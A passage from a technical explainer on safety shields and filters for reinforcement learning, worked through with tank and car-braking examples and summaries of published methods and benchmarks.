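The shield is minimal only relative to the model. Suppose at least half a litre always flows out of a particular tank each second. Opening the valve at 94 litres would then raise the level to at most 98.5 litres, which is safe, but the shield would still forbid it because the model allows an outflow of zero. To permit this action, the engineer has to justify a higher minimum outflow and compute the limits again. If the engineer changed the threshold without changing the model, the proof would no longer apply.

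### Inspecting the finished shield

To inspect the shield, the reader first compares each part of the written rule with what the designers meant, and each row of the table with the flows it assumes. For the tank, this takes a few minutes and would reveal the missing XXX terms.

The inspector next checks the states on either side of each limit. The tank has four such pairs: 93 and 94 for opening, 3 and 4 for closing, 97 and 98 for staying open, and 1 and 2 for staying closed. For each pair, the inspector traces the level under the worst possible flow and checks that it stays within 1 to 99 from the allowed state but not from the forbidden one. Almost no other check catches a mistake such as writing "less than" for "at most", because a typical run rarely reaches the limits.

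When testing the boundaries, the inspector must also decide how to treat a fractional level such as 93.5 litres. The temporal-logic rule keeps the level between 0 and 100, but the specification automaton of Alshiekh and colleagues uses three labels: below 1, from 1 to 99, and above 99. The two versions agree for whole litres, but for a continuous level the automaton is a litre stricter at each end. If a tank held 93.9 litres, a gauge that rounds down would show 93, the shield would allow the valve to open, and the level could reach 99.9. This breaks the automaton's limit, but the tank doesn't overflow. The inspector should record that the extra litre covers the rounding, in case someone later removes the margin to gain capacity.

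A short program can also check a small model exhaustively. It goes through all 600 pairs, tries every allowed action with every possible change in level, and reports any move that leaves the winning region. Someone other than the shield's author should write the program, so that it is less likely to repeat a mistake in the shield.

A smaller version of the problem can be used to test the synthesis software. Suppose the safe range is only 1 to 6 litres, with the same flows and the same hold. At level 1 with the valve closed, keeping it closed could empty the tank and opening it could raise the level to 7, so level 1 is unsafe. At level 2, keeping it closed could lead to level 1 and opening it could lead to 8, so level 2 is unsafe too. The same reasoning rules out every other level, so no shield exists. If the range is 1 to 7 litres instead, opening the valve at level 1 raises the level to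 7 at most, and a shield exists. If the software gets either result wrong, it has a bug or a rule was misread.

The six-litre tank shows why an inspector must confirm that every reachable state keeps an allowed action. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) call a shield "proper" if it can supply a safe action in every state, and say that most shielding techniques don't ensure this. They check for this property before deployment, and if the check fails, the designers have to change the system or its requirements. They say the method of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantees the property automatically when states and actions are discrete.

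Counting the actions in each state's list is not enough for this check. In the tool that Pranger and Könighofer describe, a state where no action meets the risk threshold still gets a list of the actions with the lowest risk. This is sensible at runtime, since the system has to do something. But in a worst-case shield for the six-litre tank, every action has a risk of 1, so all the actions would tie for the lowest and the shield would look as permissive as possible. The inspector has to compare the stored risks with the threshold to see which lists came from this fallback rule.

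Once the system is running, the inspector can replay logged interventions. Each log entry needs the level, the current valve setting and how long it has lasted, the proposed action, and the action the shield let through. For example, suppose the valve has been closed for ten seconds at 95 litres and the agent proposes to open it. The shield blocks this because 95 + 6 = 101. If the replay gives a different result, the running code doesn't match the shield the engineers checked.

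A log of interventions records only the actions the shield refused. Allowing a dangerous action is a more serious error than refusing a safe one, so the inspector should also replay a sample of accepted actions, especially those near the limits. The same log shows whether the level ever changed faster than the model allows. If it did, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies.

### What a person can check and what depends on the tool

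A person can check everything in the tank example except the software that runs the finished rules. The formula has four parts, the automaton has six states, and the backward search fits on a page. Larger shields depend more on the synthesis tool, and the current workflow shows where people must trust it.

Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy is a Python library built on Tempest, which they believe is the only available tool for synthesising shields in probabilistic environments. The user supplies a model written in the PRISM modelling language, a safety property and a risk threshold. In one of their examples, the property is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and the threshold is 0.05. A wrapper around the training environment translates each observation into a state of the model, looks up the risks and applies the shield.

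A person can read the property and the threshold, and also the model if it is short. For the grid worlds that come with the library, the software generates the model, and Pranger and Könighofer say that the user is "not required to write or inspect" it. This makes shielding easier to try, but someone still needs to read the model in a shielded baseline, because every guarantee depends on it. For other environments, the user also has to write the function that translates observations into states, and can test it on observations whose correct state is known.

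The risk calculation is harder to check. Tempest relies on Storm, a large program for analysing probabilistic models, and few users could audit its code. Risk calculations also often work by successive approximation, and stopping too early can underestimate the risk. Until the 2026 version, Tempest had no sound algorithms for games that combine chance with an opponent, so its results for those games lacked the guarantee that it gave for ordinary Markov decision processes. The tank example doesn't have this problem because its backward search only adds states to a set and doesn't approximate any numbers.

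Checking a winning region is easier than finding one, so users don't have to trust the tool's answer entirely. A separate program can confirm in a single pass that the region contains the starting state and no unsafe state, that every state in it has at least one allowed action, and that no allowed action can lead outside it. This program needs no backward search and can be short enough to read, even if the tool that produced the region is not. The check is harder for probabilistic shields because it has to compare numbers as well as sets.

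The single pass establishes only correctness, so the overcautious shield that opens the valve only below 50 litres would pass too. To find out whether a shield blocks more than the model requires, someone has to take a refused action and look for a sequence of flows that would make it dangerous. For the tank, this takes one line of arithmetic, but for a large model the synthesis tool has to do the search.

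## How do filters work when states and actions are continuous?

The tank's shield can be a table of every case because the water level is a whole number of litres and the valve has only two settings. A car's speed, its distance from an obstacle and the pressure on its brakes can take any value within a range, so the car's filter needs a calculation instead of a table.

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it at b = 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) that is 40 metres.

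A braking filter has to check speed as well as distance. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so no fixed braking distance suits every speed. The rule "brake fully once the obstacle is within 30 metres" is easy to read, but a car that follows it at 20 m/s hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The rule prevents a collision only up to about 17 m/s, and at low speeds it is far too strict. At 5 m/s the car needs 2.5 metres to stop, so the rule makes it stop 27.5 metres short of the obstacle.

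The car's safe set contains every combination of gap and speed with

h = gap − v²/(2b) ≥ 0.

The quantity h is the distance that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. At 20 m/s with a 50-metre gap, h is 10 metres.

Every filter described below depends on the value of b. As with the tank, the model has to be conservative, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) requires of all provably safe methods. If a wet road might reduce braking to 4 m/s², engineers have to use b = 4. The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 50 metres, and the 10-metre margin disappears.

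### Switching to the brakes

The simplest filter is a switch. At each control step, it calculates where the learner's action would leave the car one step later. If the car could still stop from there, the filter allows the action; otherwise, the filter applies the brakes fully.

With a control step of Δt and a proposed acceleration a, the filter allows the action if

gap − vΔt − ½aΔt² ≥ (v + aΔt)²/(2b).

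Suppose the filter runs ten times a second and the learner proposes holding 20 m/s. The car travels 2 metres before the next check and then needs 40 metres to stop, so the filter allows this action at distances of 42 metres or more. If the learner proposes accelerating at 3 m/s², the minimum distance rises to 43.2 metres, because the car will be going slightly faster when it starts to brake.

A filter that checked only the present state would not account for the distance covered during the step. At a gap of 40.5 metres, it would let the car hold its speed because the car needs only 40 metres to stop. One step later the gap would be 38.5 metres, and even full braking would end in a collision at about 4 m/s. The filter must also allow for slow brakes. If they take 0.3 seconds to respond, a car moving at 20 m/s travels another 6 metres before it starts to slow.

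The induction used for the tank also works here, because full braking never takes the car out of the safe set. As long as the measurements and the model are right, the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the learner proposes. Checking the end of each step is enough because the car only moves forwards, but some systems can break a rule and recover between checks. The filter needs only a few multiplications per step, and the whole safety condition is one inequality that a person can inspect.

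The drawback is that the filter intervenes abruptly. If the learner keeps accelerating near the limit, the filter can alternate between the throttle and full braking. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. One remedy is to latch the fallback, keeping it in control until a separate condition holds, such as the car's speed dropping to 10 m/s.

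### Simulating the fallback

The switch has a short formula because straight-line braking is easy to solve on paper. A running robot's stopping distance has no such short formula, but a computer can simulate the robot trying to stop from its current state.

Bastani (2019) builds a filter on this idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. At every step the filter does the following:

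1. It simulates the learner's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely, without passing through a forbidden state, the filter executes the learner's action.
4. Otherwise, it executes the fallback.

For the car, the fallback is full braking and the final state is standing still. At 20 m/s with a 50-metre gap, the simulated car accelerates for a tenth of a second, brakes for about 41 steps, and stops with nearly 7 metres to spare, so the filter accepts the action. With a 43-metre gap, the simulated car hits the obstacle, so the filter brakes instead.

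N has to be large enough for the fallback to finish. If N is 30, the simulation ends with the car still moving at about 5 m/s, so the filter refuses an action that was safe. A short horizon therefore makes the filter stricter but not less safe. Bastani applies the same logic to time limits. If the check takes too long, the filter can stop it and refuse the action.

Bastani proves that the system stays safe forever if it starts in a state the fallback can keep safe. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, and that the system perceives obstacles accurately. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. The running time grows in proportion to N and is short for the car. By contrast, proving safety in advance from every state can take time that grows exponentially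 with the number of state variables.

The F-16's ground collision system also belongs to this family. Hobbs and colleagues report that it has to begin its recovery when its projected recovery path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain.

Here, an engineer can inspect the simulated trajectory behind any decision by replaying it and seeing where the car would have stopped. Each replay explains only one decision, whereas the switch's inequality covers all of them.

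A rollout filter can also be overcautious because it judges an action by what the fallback could do next. Suppose the learner is about to turn into a side road just before the obstacle. With 41 metres left at 20 m/s, there is no longer room to brake in a straight line, so the filter brakes even though the turn would have avoided the obstacle. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a comparison of three related designs. One of them, gatekeeper, simulates the learner for longer and looks for the latest moment when the fallback could still take over safely. If the car could follow the learner into the side road and brake there, gatekeeper allows the turn.

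Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper allows the learner's action wherever Bastani's filter does, and it may do so in more states. But gatekeeper has to simulate the learner's policy over many steps. A training update partway through an approved sequence of steps would make that simulation outdated, so the check is no longer fully independent of the learner.

### Explicit and implicit safe sets

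The switch uses an explicit safe set. Engineers derive the boundary h = 0 beforehand, so the switch only has to evaluate h. The rollout filter uses an implicit safe set, which has no written boundary and consists of the states from which the simulated fallback succeeds. For the car, both methods give the same set, apart from small time-step effects, because the braking simulation has an exact solution.

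Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compare explicit and implicit checks in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Explicit checks tend to run faster, but implicit ones can be easier to build because it is hard to write down a safe set that is correct without being much too small.

Most implicit filters still contain a small explicit set of states where the simulation can end. For the car, the obvious choice is standing still. An engineer could instead prove that the car can always stop from 10 m/s when at least 10 metres remain, and end the simulation once the car reaches that state. Starting from 20 m/s, the simulation then needs 20 braking steps instead of 40. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which working out a larger set in advance allows a shorter simulation.

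They also find implicit checks easier to adapt, because a change in the system may only require new simulation parameters. But model and measurement errors can build up along a long simulated path. An explicit formula is better for a baseline that people are supposed to read, provided someone can derive one that isn't too strict. An inspector can test the formula on both sides of the boundary, as with the tank, but can usually only sample an implicit set.

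### A fallback that nobody has proved safe

In the original Simplex architecture, engineers must prove that the fallback is safe before they use it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* ("CPS" means cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical equipment). Their fallback can be any program, including a neural network, and it can make mistakes.

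The method always keeps a verified plan in memory. At each step, the learner proposes a command, and the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with that command. A decision module simulates the sequence. If the sequence keeps the system safe permanently, the module stores it in place of the old plan and executes the first command. If not, the module discards it and executes the next command of the old plan.

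For the car, the stored plan might be to accelerate for one step, then brake for 41 steps and keep the brakes on. If the learner next proposes more acceleration and a faulty fallback controller proposes braking too gently to avoid a collision, the module rejects that sequence and starts the full braking from the stored plan. It does the same if either controller crashes or the check runs out of time.

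Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, if it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every plan would also keep the system safe, so they prove in a second theorem that the learner keeps control at every step if it only proposes commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

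In one simulated test of the design, twelve robots crossed a circle to opposite sides. The decision module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and all the robots arrived without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other, above the required 1.7. In another test, neural networks designed to prevent collisions between two aircraft guided three F-16s. On their own, the networks let two of the aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet.

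The guarantee still depends on the model. If the model includes uncertainty, the module has to calculate all the states the system might reach, not just simulate one path. For seven robots, this took about 2 milliseconds. Simulating aircraft is more demanding. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, with a decision every two seconds. At that rate, a single process simulating 15 aircraft could look only about 7 seconds ahead between decisions. More processors or faster code would extend this, but if checks regularly finished late, the system would keep following old plans.

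Engineers therefore don't need to inspect the inside of the fallback controller, but they do have to check the model, the simulator and the test for permanent safety. The car passes that test if it has stopped. The aircraft must have been moving apart for several seconds with their wings nearly level, and the test assumes that they then fly straight and level. Engineers can replay the stored plan like any other simulated path.

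### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

With a control barrier function, the filter intervenes gradually. It limits how fast the margin h can shrink and tightens that limit as h gets smaller, rather than waiting until h is nearly gone and then braking fully.

The signs need care. Here h is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it, and the acceleration a is positive when the car speeds up towards the obstacle and negative when it brakes. The gap shrinks at speed v, so

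dh/dt = −v − va/b.

At a constant speed of 20 m/s, the margin shrinks by 20 metres every second. Under full braking (a = −b), the margin stays the same, because every metre the car travels also shortens its stopping distance by a metre.

The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive tuning constant, measured per second. Substituting the expression for dh/dt and solving for a gives a limit on acceleration for a moving car:

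a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With a 50-metre gap at 20 m/s, h is 10 metres.

| Tuning constant α | Fastest the margin may shrink | Limit on acceleration | Meaning | Gap at which the car can no longer hold 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 10 m/s | 5 × (10/20 − 1) = −2.5 m/s² | Must brake at half strength or more | Below 60 m |
| 3 per second | 30 m/s | 5 × (30/20 − 1) = +2.5 m/s² | May still speed up | Below 46.7 m |

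Both settings use the same safe set, but braking starts earlier and more gently with a small α than with a large one. At the boundary, where h = 0, both limits equal −5 m/s², which is full braking.

A wrong sign can reverse the filter's behaviour. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, the printed condition, read literally, turns the backup controller on when h is large and off near the boundary, but their explanation makes clear that they mean the opposite. An inspector should therefore check the condition with numbers for one state deep inside the safe set and one near the edge.

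The formula gives a second reason to include speed. If the barrier were "gap minus 30 metres", its rate of change would be −v. That doesn't include the acceleration, so the filter couldn't turn the condition into a brake command.

If h starts at zero or above and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative. Full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set, so the filter always has an allowed command. This guarantee assumes that the model is accurate and that the filter adjusts the command continuously. A filter that acts only ten times a second can overshoot between updates, so it needs an extra margin or a version of the condition designed for discrete steps.

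When the learner's command breaks the limit, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed command, a form of projection. For the car, the filter takes the smaller of the learner's acceleration and the limit. With several controls and constraints, it solves a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can often solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) develops this approach and demonstrates it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. A person can still read h, α and the constraints, but has to confirm that there is always a command within the limits of the brakes and engine that satisfies every constraint.

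The method has also worked on a full-size truck. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes a filter that kept the truck's distance from a lead car, in metres, to at least 1.8 times the truck's speed in metres per second. The cruise controller led to a collision without the filter but behaved safely with it. The rule accounts for speed, but it is designed for following another vehicle. With a stationary obstacle and braking at 5 m/s², it would fail above 18 m/s because the stopping distance would be more than 1.8 times the speed.

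Finding h is the hard part. One solution combines barriers with rollouts by simulating the fallback and applying the barrier condition at points along the simulated path. Kim and colleagues note that this filter uses the fallback only to construct the constraints and never executes it directly. Hobbs and colleagues compared explicit and implicit versions of the switch and the barrier filter on a problem like the car's, and the two versions of each behaved almost identically. The choice of version mainly changed what the engineers had to supply.

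Engineers can also train a barrier function from data. In the running example of *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), learned methods did better than classical ones, but a filter trained this way counts as a learned safety method.

### Planning a stop at every step

The rollout filter tests one fixed manoeuvre. A predictive safety filter searches for any sequence of actions that would work. At each step, it solves a short planning problem:

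- choose the next N actions so that the first is as close as possible to the learner's;
- obey the model and the limits on the brakes and engine;
- stay out of forbidden states throughout;
- end in a terminal set, a group of states already known to be safe.

The filter executes the first action of its plan and plans again at the next step. If it can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) describes this scheme for linear systems, and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) covers nonlinear ones.

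The terminal set is essential. Suppose the filter plans only one second ahead and checks only for collisions during that second. At 20 m/s with a 35-metre gap, full braking passes the check because the car travels only 17.5 metres. But the car is then moving at 15 m/s with 17.5 metres left, and it needs 22.5 metres to stop. Requiring the plan to end with the car stopped, or at least with h ≥ 0, rules out such plans.

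The filters can produce very different accelerations in the same situation. The table shows the acceleration each one produces at 20 m/s when the learner selects 3 m/s², the engine's maximum. The control step is 0.1 seconds, and the predictive filter plans far enough ahead for the car to stop.

| Gap | Switch or rollout | Barrier, α = 1 | Barrier, α = 3 | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
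| 60 m | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| 50 m | +3 | −2.5 | +2.5 | +3 |
| 43 m | −5 | −4.25 | −2.75 | about +2.4 |

At 43 metres, the learner's chosen acceleration is slightly too high. The switch replaces it with full braking, while the predictive filter reduces it just enough that the car can still stop in time. The predictive filter stays closest to the learner's choice, but it leaves no margin, so the car must brake fully from the next step onward. A barrier filter intervenes earlier to avoid this.

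The predictive filter guarantees safety if the first planning problem has a solution, the model is correct, and a known controller can keep the system in the terminal set. When the model is uncertain, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* tightens the constraints to leave room for a widening band around the plan that contains the true path with a chosen probability.

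Of the four designs, a predictive safety filter usually needs the most computation at run time. In the car example, it solves a quadratic program with about 40 accelerations to choose, which a modern processor can do quickly. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem can have many local solutions, and a solver may miss a valid plan or take too long. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) moves some of the work offline by calculating a safe set and a backup controller in advance. It describes both explicitly, which also gives an inspector more to read.

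In the standard design, a person can read the model, the limits and the terminal condition, but can't easily retrace how the solver reached its answer. A short program can check an accepted plan by simulating it and confirming that it ends safely. Checking a report that no plan exists is much harder, because it requires ruling out every possible sequence of actions. If that report is wrong, the filter falls back on its last plan and the car brakes unnecessarily.

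## What does filtering do to learning?

A filter changes both the actions the system takes and the data the learner trains on. In the previous section's example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 43 metres from the obstacle. If the learner selects an acceleration of 3 m/s², the switch applies the brakes instead, and the learner observes the car slowing down. What it learns depends on how the filter picks the substitute action and which action the training software records.

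### One policy behind different filters

Suppose the car has only three commands: speed up at 3 m/s², hold the speed, or brake fully. In the state above, the policy picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Holding the speed requires a gap of at least 42 metres and speeding up requires 43.2, so at 43 metres only speeding up is unsafe. Every filter removes that command and must reassign its probability of 0.5 to holding the speed, braking, or both.

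| Filter | Speed up | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement by the fallback (full braking) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Replacement by a random safe command | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Projection to the nearest safe command | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose a policy gives probability 0.5 to an unsafe command, 0.3 to holding speed and 0.2 to braking. Masking removes the unsafe command and rescales the rest, so holding rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and braking to 0.4, which keeps their ratio at three to two. Replacing the unsafe command with the fallback adds the whole 0.5 to braking, so the car brakes 70% of the time instead of 20%. Replacing it with a random safe command splits the 0.5 evenly between holding and braking. Krasowski and colleagues note that this encourages exploration but discourages the agent from using what it has already learned. Projection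 adds the whole 0.5 to holding speed, the nearest safe command.

With continuous actions, projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set. Suppose the policy chooses evenly among all accelerations from −5 to 3 m/s². At 43 metres the highest safe value is about 2.4, so around 7 percent of the choices exceed it, and projection changes all of them to that value. The agent therefore tries the limit often, but it tries each milder acceleration no more often than before. Krasowski and colleagues also found in their experiments that an action on the boundary often leads to a state with few safe actions, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost no choice. The car reaches this point in one step, because it has to brake fully after accelerating at the limit.

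Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no earlier method for this and propose shrinking the agent's range of actions to fit inside the safe set. A command halfway along the original range then becomes one halfway along the new range, and the policy keeps its shape. Their method requires the two ranges to have the same centre, which can rule out useful actions. The car's commands run from −5 to 3, so their centre is −1. A range with that centre and an upper limit of 2.4 starts at about −4.4, so the agent would lose its hardest braking.

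Masking also affects how a learner should value later states. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, which is the return the agent can expect after taking it. It updates each estimate toward a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With a mask, the target should use the best safe action. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the safe actions in the next state have estimated values of 4 and 3, and a forbidden action has an estimate of 10. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the software omits the mask from this calculation, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The agent can never take the forbidden action to correct its estimate, so the error persists and spreads to earlier states.

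### Which action should receive the reward?

Suppose the car receives a reward of −2 for the time it lost by braking at 43 metres. The software could record this reward with speeding up, the action the learner chose, or with braking, the action the car took. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record such a step. In the example below, if the record includes a penalty, each intervention subtracts one more point from the learner's reward.

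| Record | What the software stores | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The learner's action and the reward the car received | Speed up, −2 |
| Penalty | The same, with a deduction for the intervention | Speed up, −3 |
| Safe action | The executed action and the reward the car received | Brake, −2 |
| Both | A penalty entry and a safe-action entry | Speed up, −3, and brake, −2 |

All four store the state the car actually reached. When the filter does not intervene, the chosen and executed actions are the same, so all four records are identical.

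The naive record treats the filter as part of the environment. In this state, the command "speed up" makes the car brake and earns the agent a reward of −2. This is accurate, but it gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues note that an optimal policy may even include such proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that they stop, so the shield has to stay on after training under either record.

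The safe-action record is accurate too, since the car braked and received −2. Whether an algorithm can use this record depends on the algorithm's assumptions about where its data came from.

An on-policy algorithm learns from actions its current policy has just chosen. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used example, makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. The calculation assumes each action appears in the data about as often as the policy picks it. In the three-command example, the policy brakes with probability 0.2. If the fallback replaces unsafe commands and the software stores what the car did, braking makes up 70 percent of the data. PPO then gives braking three and a half times the weight it should have. The naive and penalty records avoid this problem because they store the policy's own choices.

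An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose, including an older version of its own. One example is a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate action values. It learns from what happened after the car braked, and it matters much less which policy chose to brake. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expected the safe-action record to suit off-policy algorithms better. That record still omits the refused action, so the network has to estimate that action's value without data from that state. Recording both the safe and refused actions supplies the missing data.

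Projection can interfere with learning even when the record is correct. Some algorithms improve a policy by calculating how a small change in its action would change the return. If the policy proposes 2.9 m/s² instead of 3 and the filter turns both into 2.4, the change has no effect on the return. Krasowski and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues (2020), who found that Q-learning needs no adjustment under the naive record, but that policy-gradient methods should include the projection in their calculation. It is still unclear whether practitioners need this correction or whether a penalty is enough.

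### Testing the filters and the records

Krasowski and colleagues benchmarked all of these choices on two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor at a fixed point. The quadrotor flies in a vertical plane under bounded random disturbances. For each task, they calculated one controlled-invariant set and used it for every filter, so the filters differed only in how they changed the actions.

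They trained five algorithm variants with ten random seeds per configuration. Two were PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions. The other three were off-policy: DQN, soft actor-critic (SAC), and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). Each run lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

No filtered agent violated the safety rules on either task. Unfiltered agents violated them during training, sometimes after their performance had levelled off. The filtered agents also started with higher rewards and converged about as fast or faster.

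The quadrotor task showed clearer differences between the filters. With the naive record, averaged over the five variants, replacement by a random safe action earned more reward than projection or masking. It also needed fewer interventions than projection. (The paper reports an intervention rate for masking as well, but calculates it from the size of the safe action set, so that figure isn't comparable.)

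After training, Krasowski and colleagues ran 30 test episodes for each configuration. The table gives their results for random replacement on the quadrotor. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentage is the share of steps on which the filter intervened.

| Algorithm | Naive | Penalty | Safe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
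| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |

The paper's reward formula gives positive numbers but the reported results are negative, so the values are useful only for comparing configurations. For discrete PPO with the same filter, switching from the penalty record to the safe-action record raised interventions from almost none to 82 percent of steps. This fits the explanation about on-policy data. TD3, which is off-policy, did slightly better with the safe-action record than with the others, but the differences are no larger than the variation between its test episodes.

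For projection, Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the training curves that the safe-action record helps on average. In the test episodes, it gave slightly higher rewards than the naive record for the three off-policy algorithms, for example −0.21 instead of −0.25 with TD3. But it lowered the reward for both versions of PPO, from −0.31 to −0.44 with continuous actions and from −0.34 to −0.44 with discrete ones. The type of algorithm therefore seems a better guide to choosing a record than the type of filter.

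The ranking of the filters also changes with the algorithm. Masking scored −0.16 with TD3, better than any version of replacement or projection, but −0.15 with DQN, worse than every version of replacement (−0.05 to −0.07). The choice of substitute action matters too. Under the naive record, replacing unsafe actions with the fallback was better than random replacement for continuous PPO (−0.27 against −0.39) but much worse for discrete PPO (−0.34 against −0.13). Krasowski and colleagues say the importance of the replacement strategy is still an open question.

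The paper reports that agents trained with the penalty record outperformed the average unfiltered agent, but that average includes two algorithms that failed almost completely in the test episodes. Continuous PPO had a violation rate of 94 percent, and TD3 had 95 percent. The TD3 result is puzzling, because the paper describes it as the fastest unfiltered algorithm to converge in training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a filter improves an agent that already works. Unfiltered discrete PPO had no violations and scored −0.11, the same as its best filtered version.

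They recommend using the penalty record where possible and the safe-action record only with off-policy algorithms. For continuous actions, they found replacement the easiest filter to implement, and a fallback with a constant penalty was among the best configurations. For discrete actions, masking is simple and works well. They advise against projection unless a team already has a barrier function or a predictive filter, partly because small numerical errors can leave the optimisation without a solution. They also warn that a penalty could fail in other environments if the agent learns to avoid interventions without doing its task.

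Two tasks with simple dynamics can't establish which filter is best in general, but they do show that the record can change a result more than the filter does. A team that trained PPO behind a shield with the safe-action record might conclude that shielding ruins performance, when changing one line of the training code would have fixed the problem. The description of a shielded baseline should therefore include its record as well as its rules.

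### The best policy behind a filter

Better training can't help if the filter has removed the best policy. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that with an ideal filter, the best filtered policy earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe.

The proof starts from the largest possible safe set, which they write as Ω*. In each state s of this set, an action is safe if every next state it could lead to is also in Ω*. Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as a function φ(s, a) with two properties:

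- for any proposed action a, φ(s, a) is a safe action;
- if a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The first property prevents failures, and the second makes the filter as permissive as possible. The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter do not change.

Safety then follows by the same induction as for the tank.

To find the best return, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, as the naive record does. When the agent proposes a, the environment responds as if the agent had chosen φ(s, a). This is still an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal value V satisfies

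V(s) = max over all actions a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state after φ(s, a), and E means the expected value. (For infinitely many actions, the proof uses the supremum in place of the maximum.)

An agent without a filter that has to choose only safe actions faces a similar equation:

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)].

The two maximums are equal because both agents choose from the same set of outcomes. As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) produces only safe actions, by the first property, and every safe action, by the second, since safe actions pass through unchanged. Because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so both agents have the same optimal value in every state of Ω*.

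Suppose that for the three-command car, holding the speed is worth 5, braking is worth 2, and speeding up would be worth 10 without the filter. The filter replaces speeding up with full braking, so proposing to speed up is also worth only 2. The agent's best proposal is to hold the speed, which gives it 5, the same as if it could choose only between the two safe actions. Even a replacement as crude as full braking doesn't lower the value the agent can eventually reach, because the best policy doesn't propose speeding up.

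Oh and colleagues show that any policy that might leave Ω* has some chance of failure, so a policy can't gain safe options by leaving it. If a policy could stay safe with certainty from some state outside Ω*, adding that state and the others the policy visits to Ω* would make a larger safe set. But Ω* is already the largest safe set, so no such state exists.

The theorem also covers near-optimal policies. If a trained policy's value in the filtered environment is within ε of the best, running the policy through the same filter gives a safe policy whose value is within ε of the best safe policy's.

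### What the theorem assumes

The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes what an algorithm reaches if it keeps learning until it converges, not how many steps that takes. Oh and colleagues show that an algorithm's convergence proof still applies in the filtered environment if its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, hold there. Many such proofs cover algorithms that store values in a table, and they don't guarantee that a large neural network will find the optimum.

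A filtered agent is compared with the best safe policy. If a dangerous shortcut would earn more reward, the filtered agent does not get that extra reward, as its designers intended.

The second property of a perfect filter is the hardest to satisfy. At a gap of 50 metres, the barrier filter with α = 1 turned an acceleration of 3 m/s² into braking at 2.5 m/s², although the car could have accelerated safely, so the filter is correct but not perfect in this sense. The proof still works for such a filter if "safe actions" is replaced by "actions that the filter can output", but the conclusion is weaker. The learner can reach the best policy that the filter allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy because the filter also blocks some safe actions.

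A filter that changes during training breaks another assumption. This affects both shields that engineers keep revising from new data and gatekeeper, which simulates the learner's own policy.

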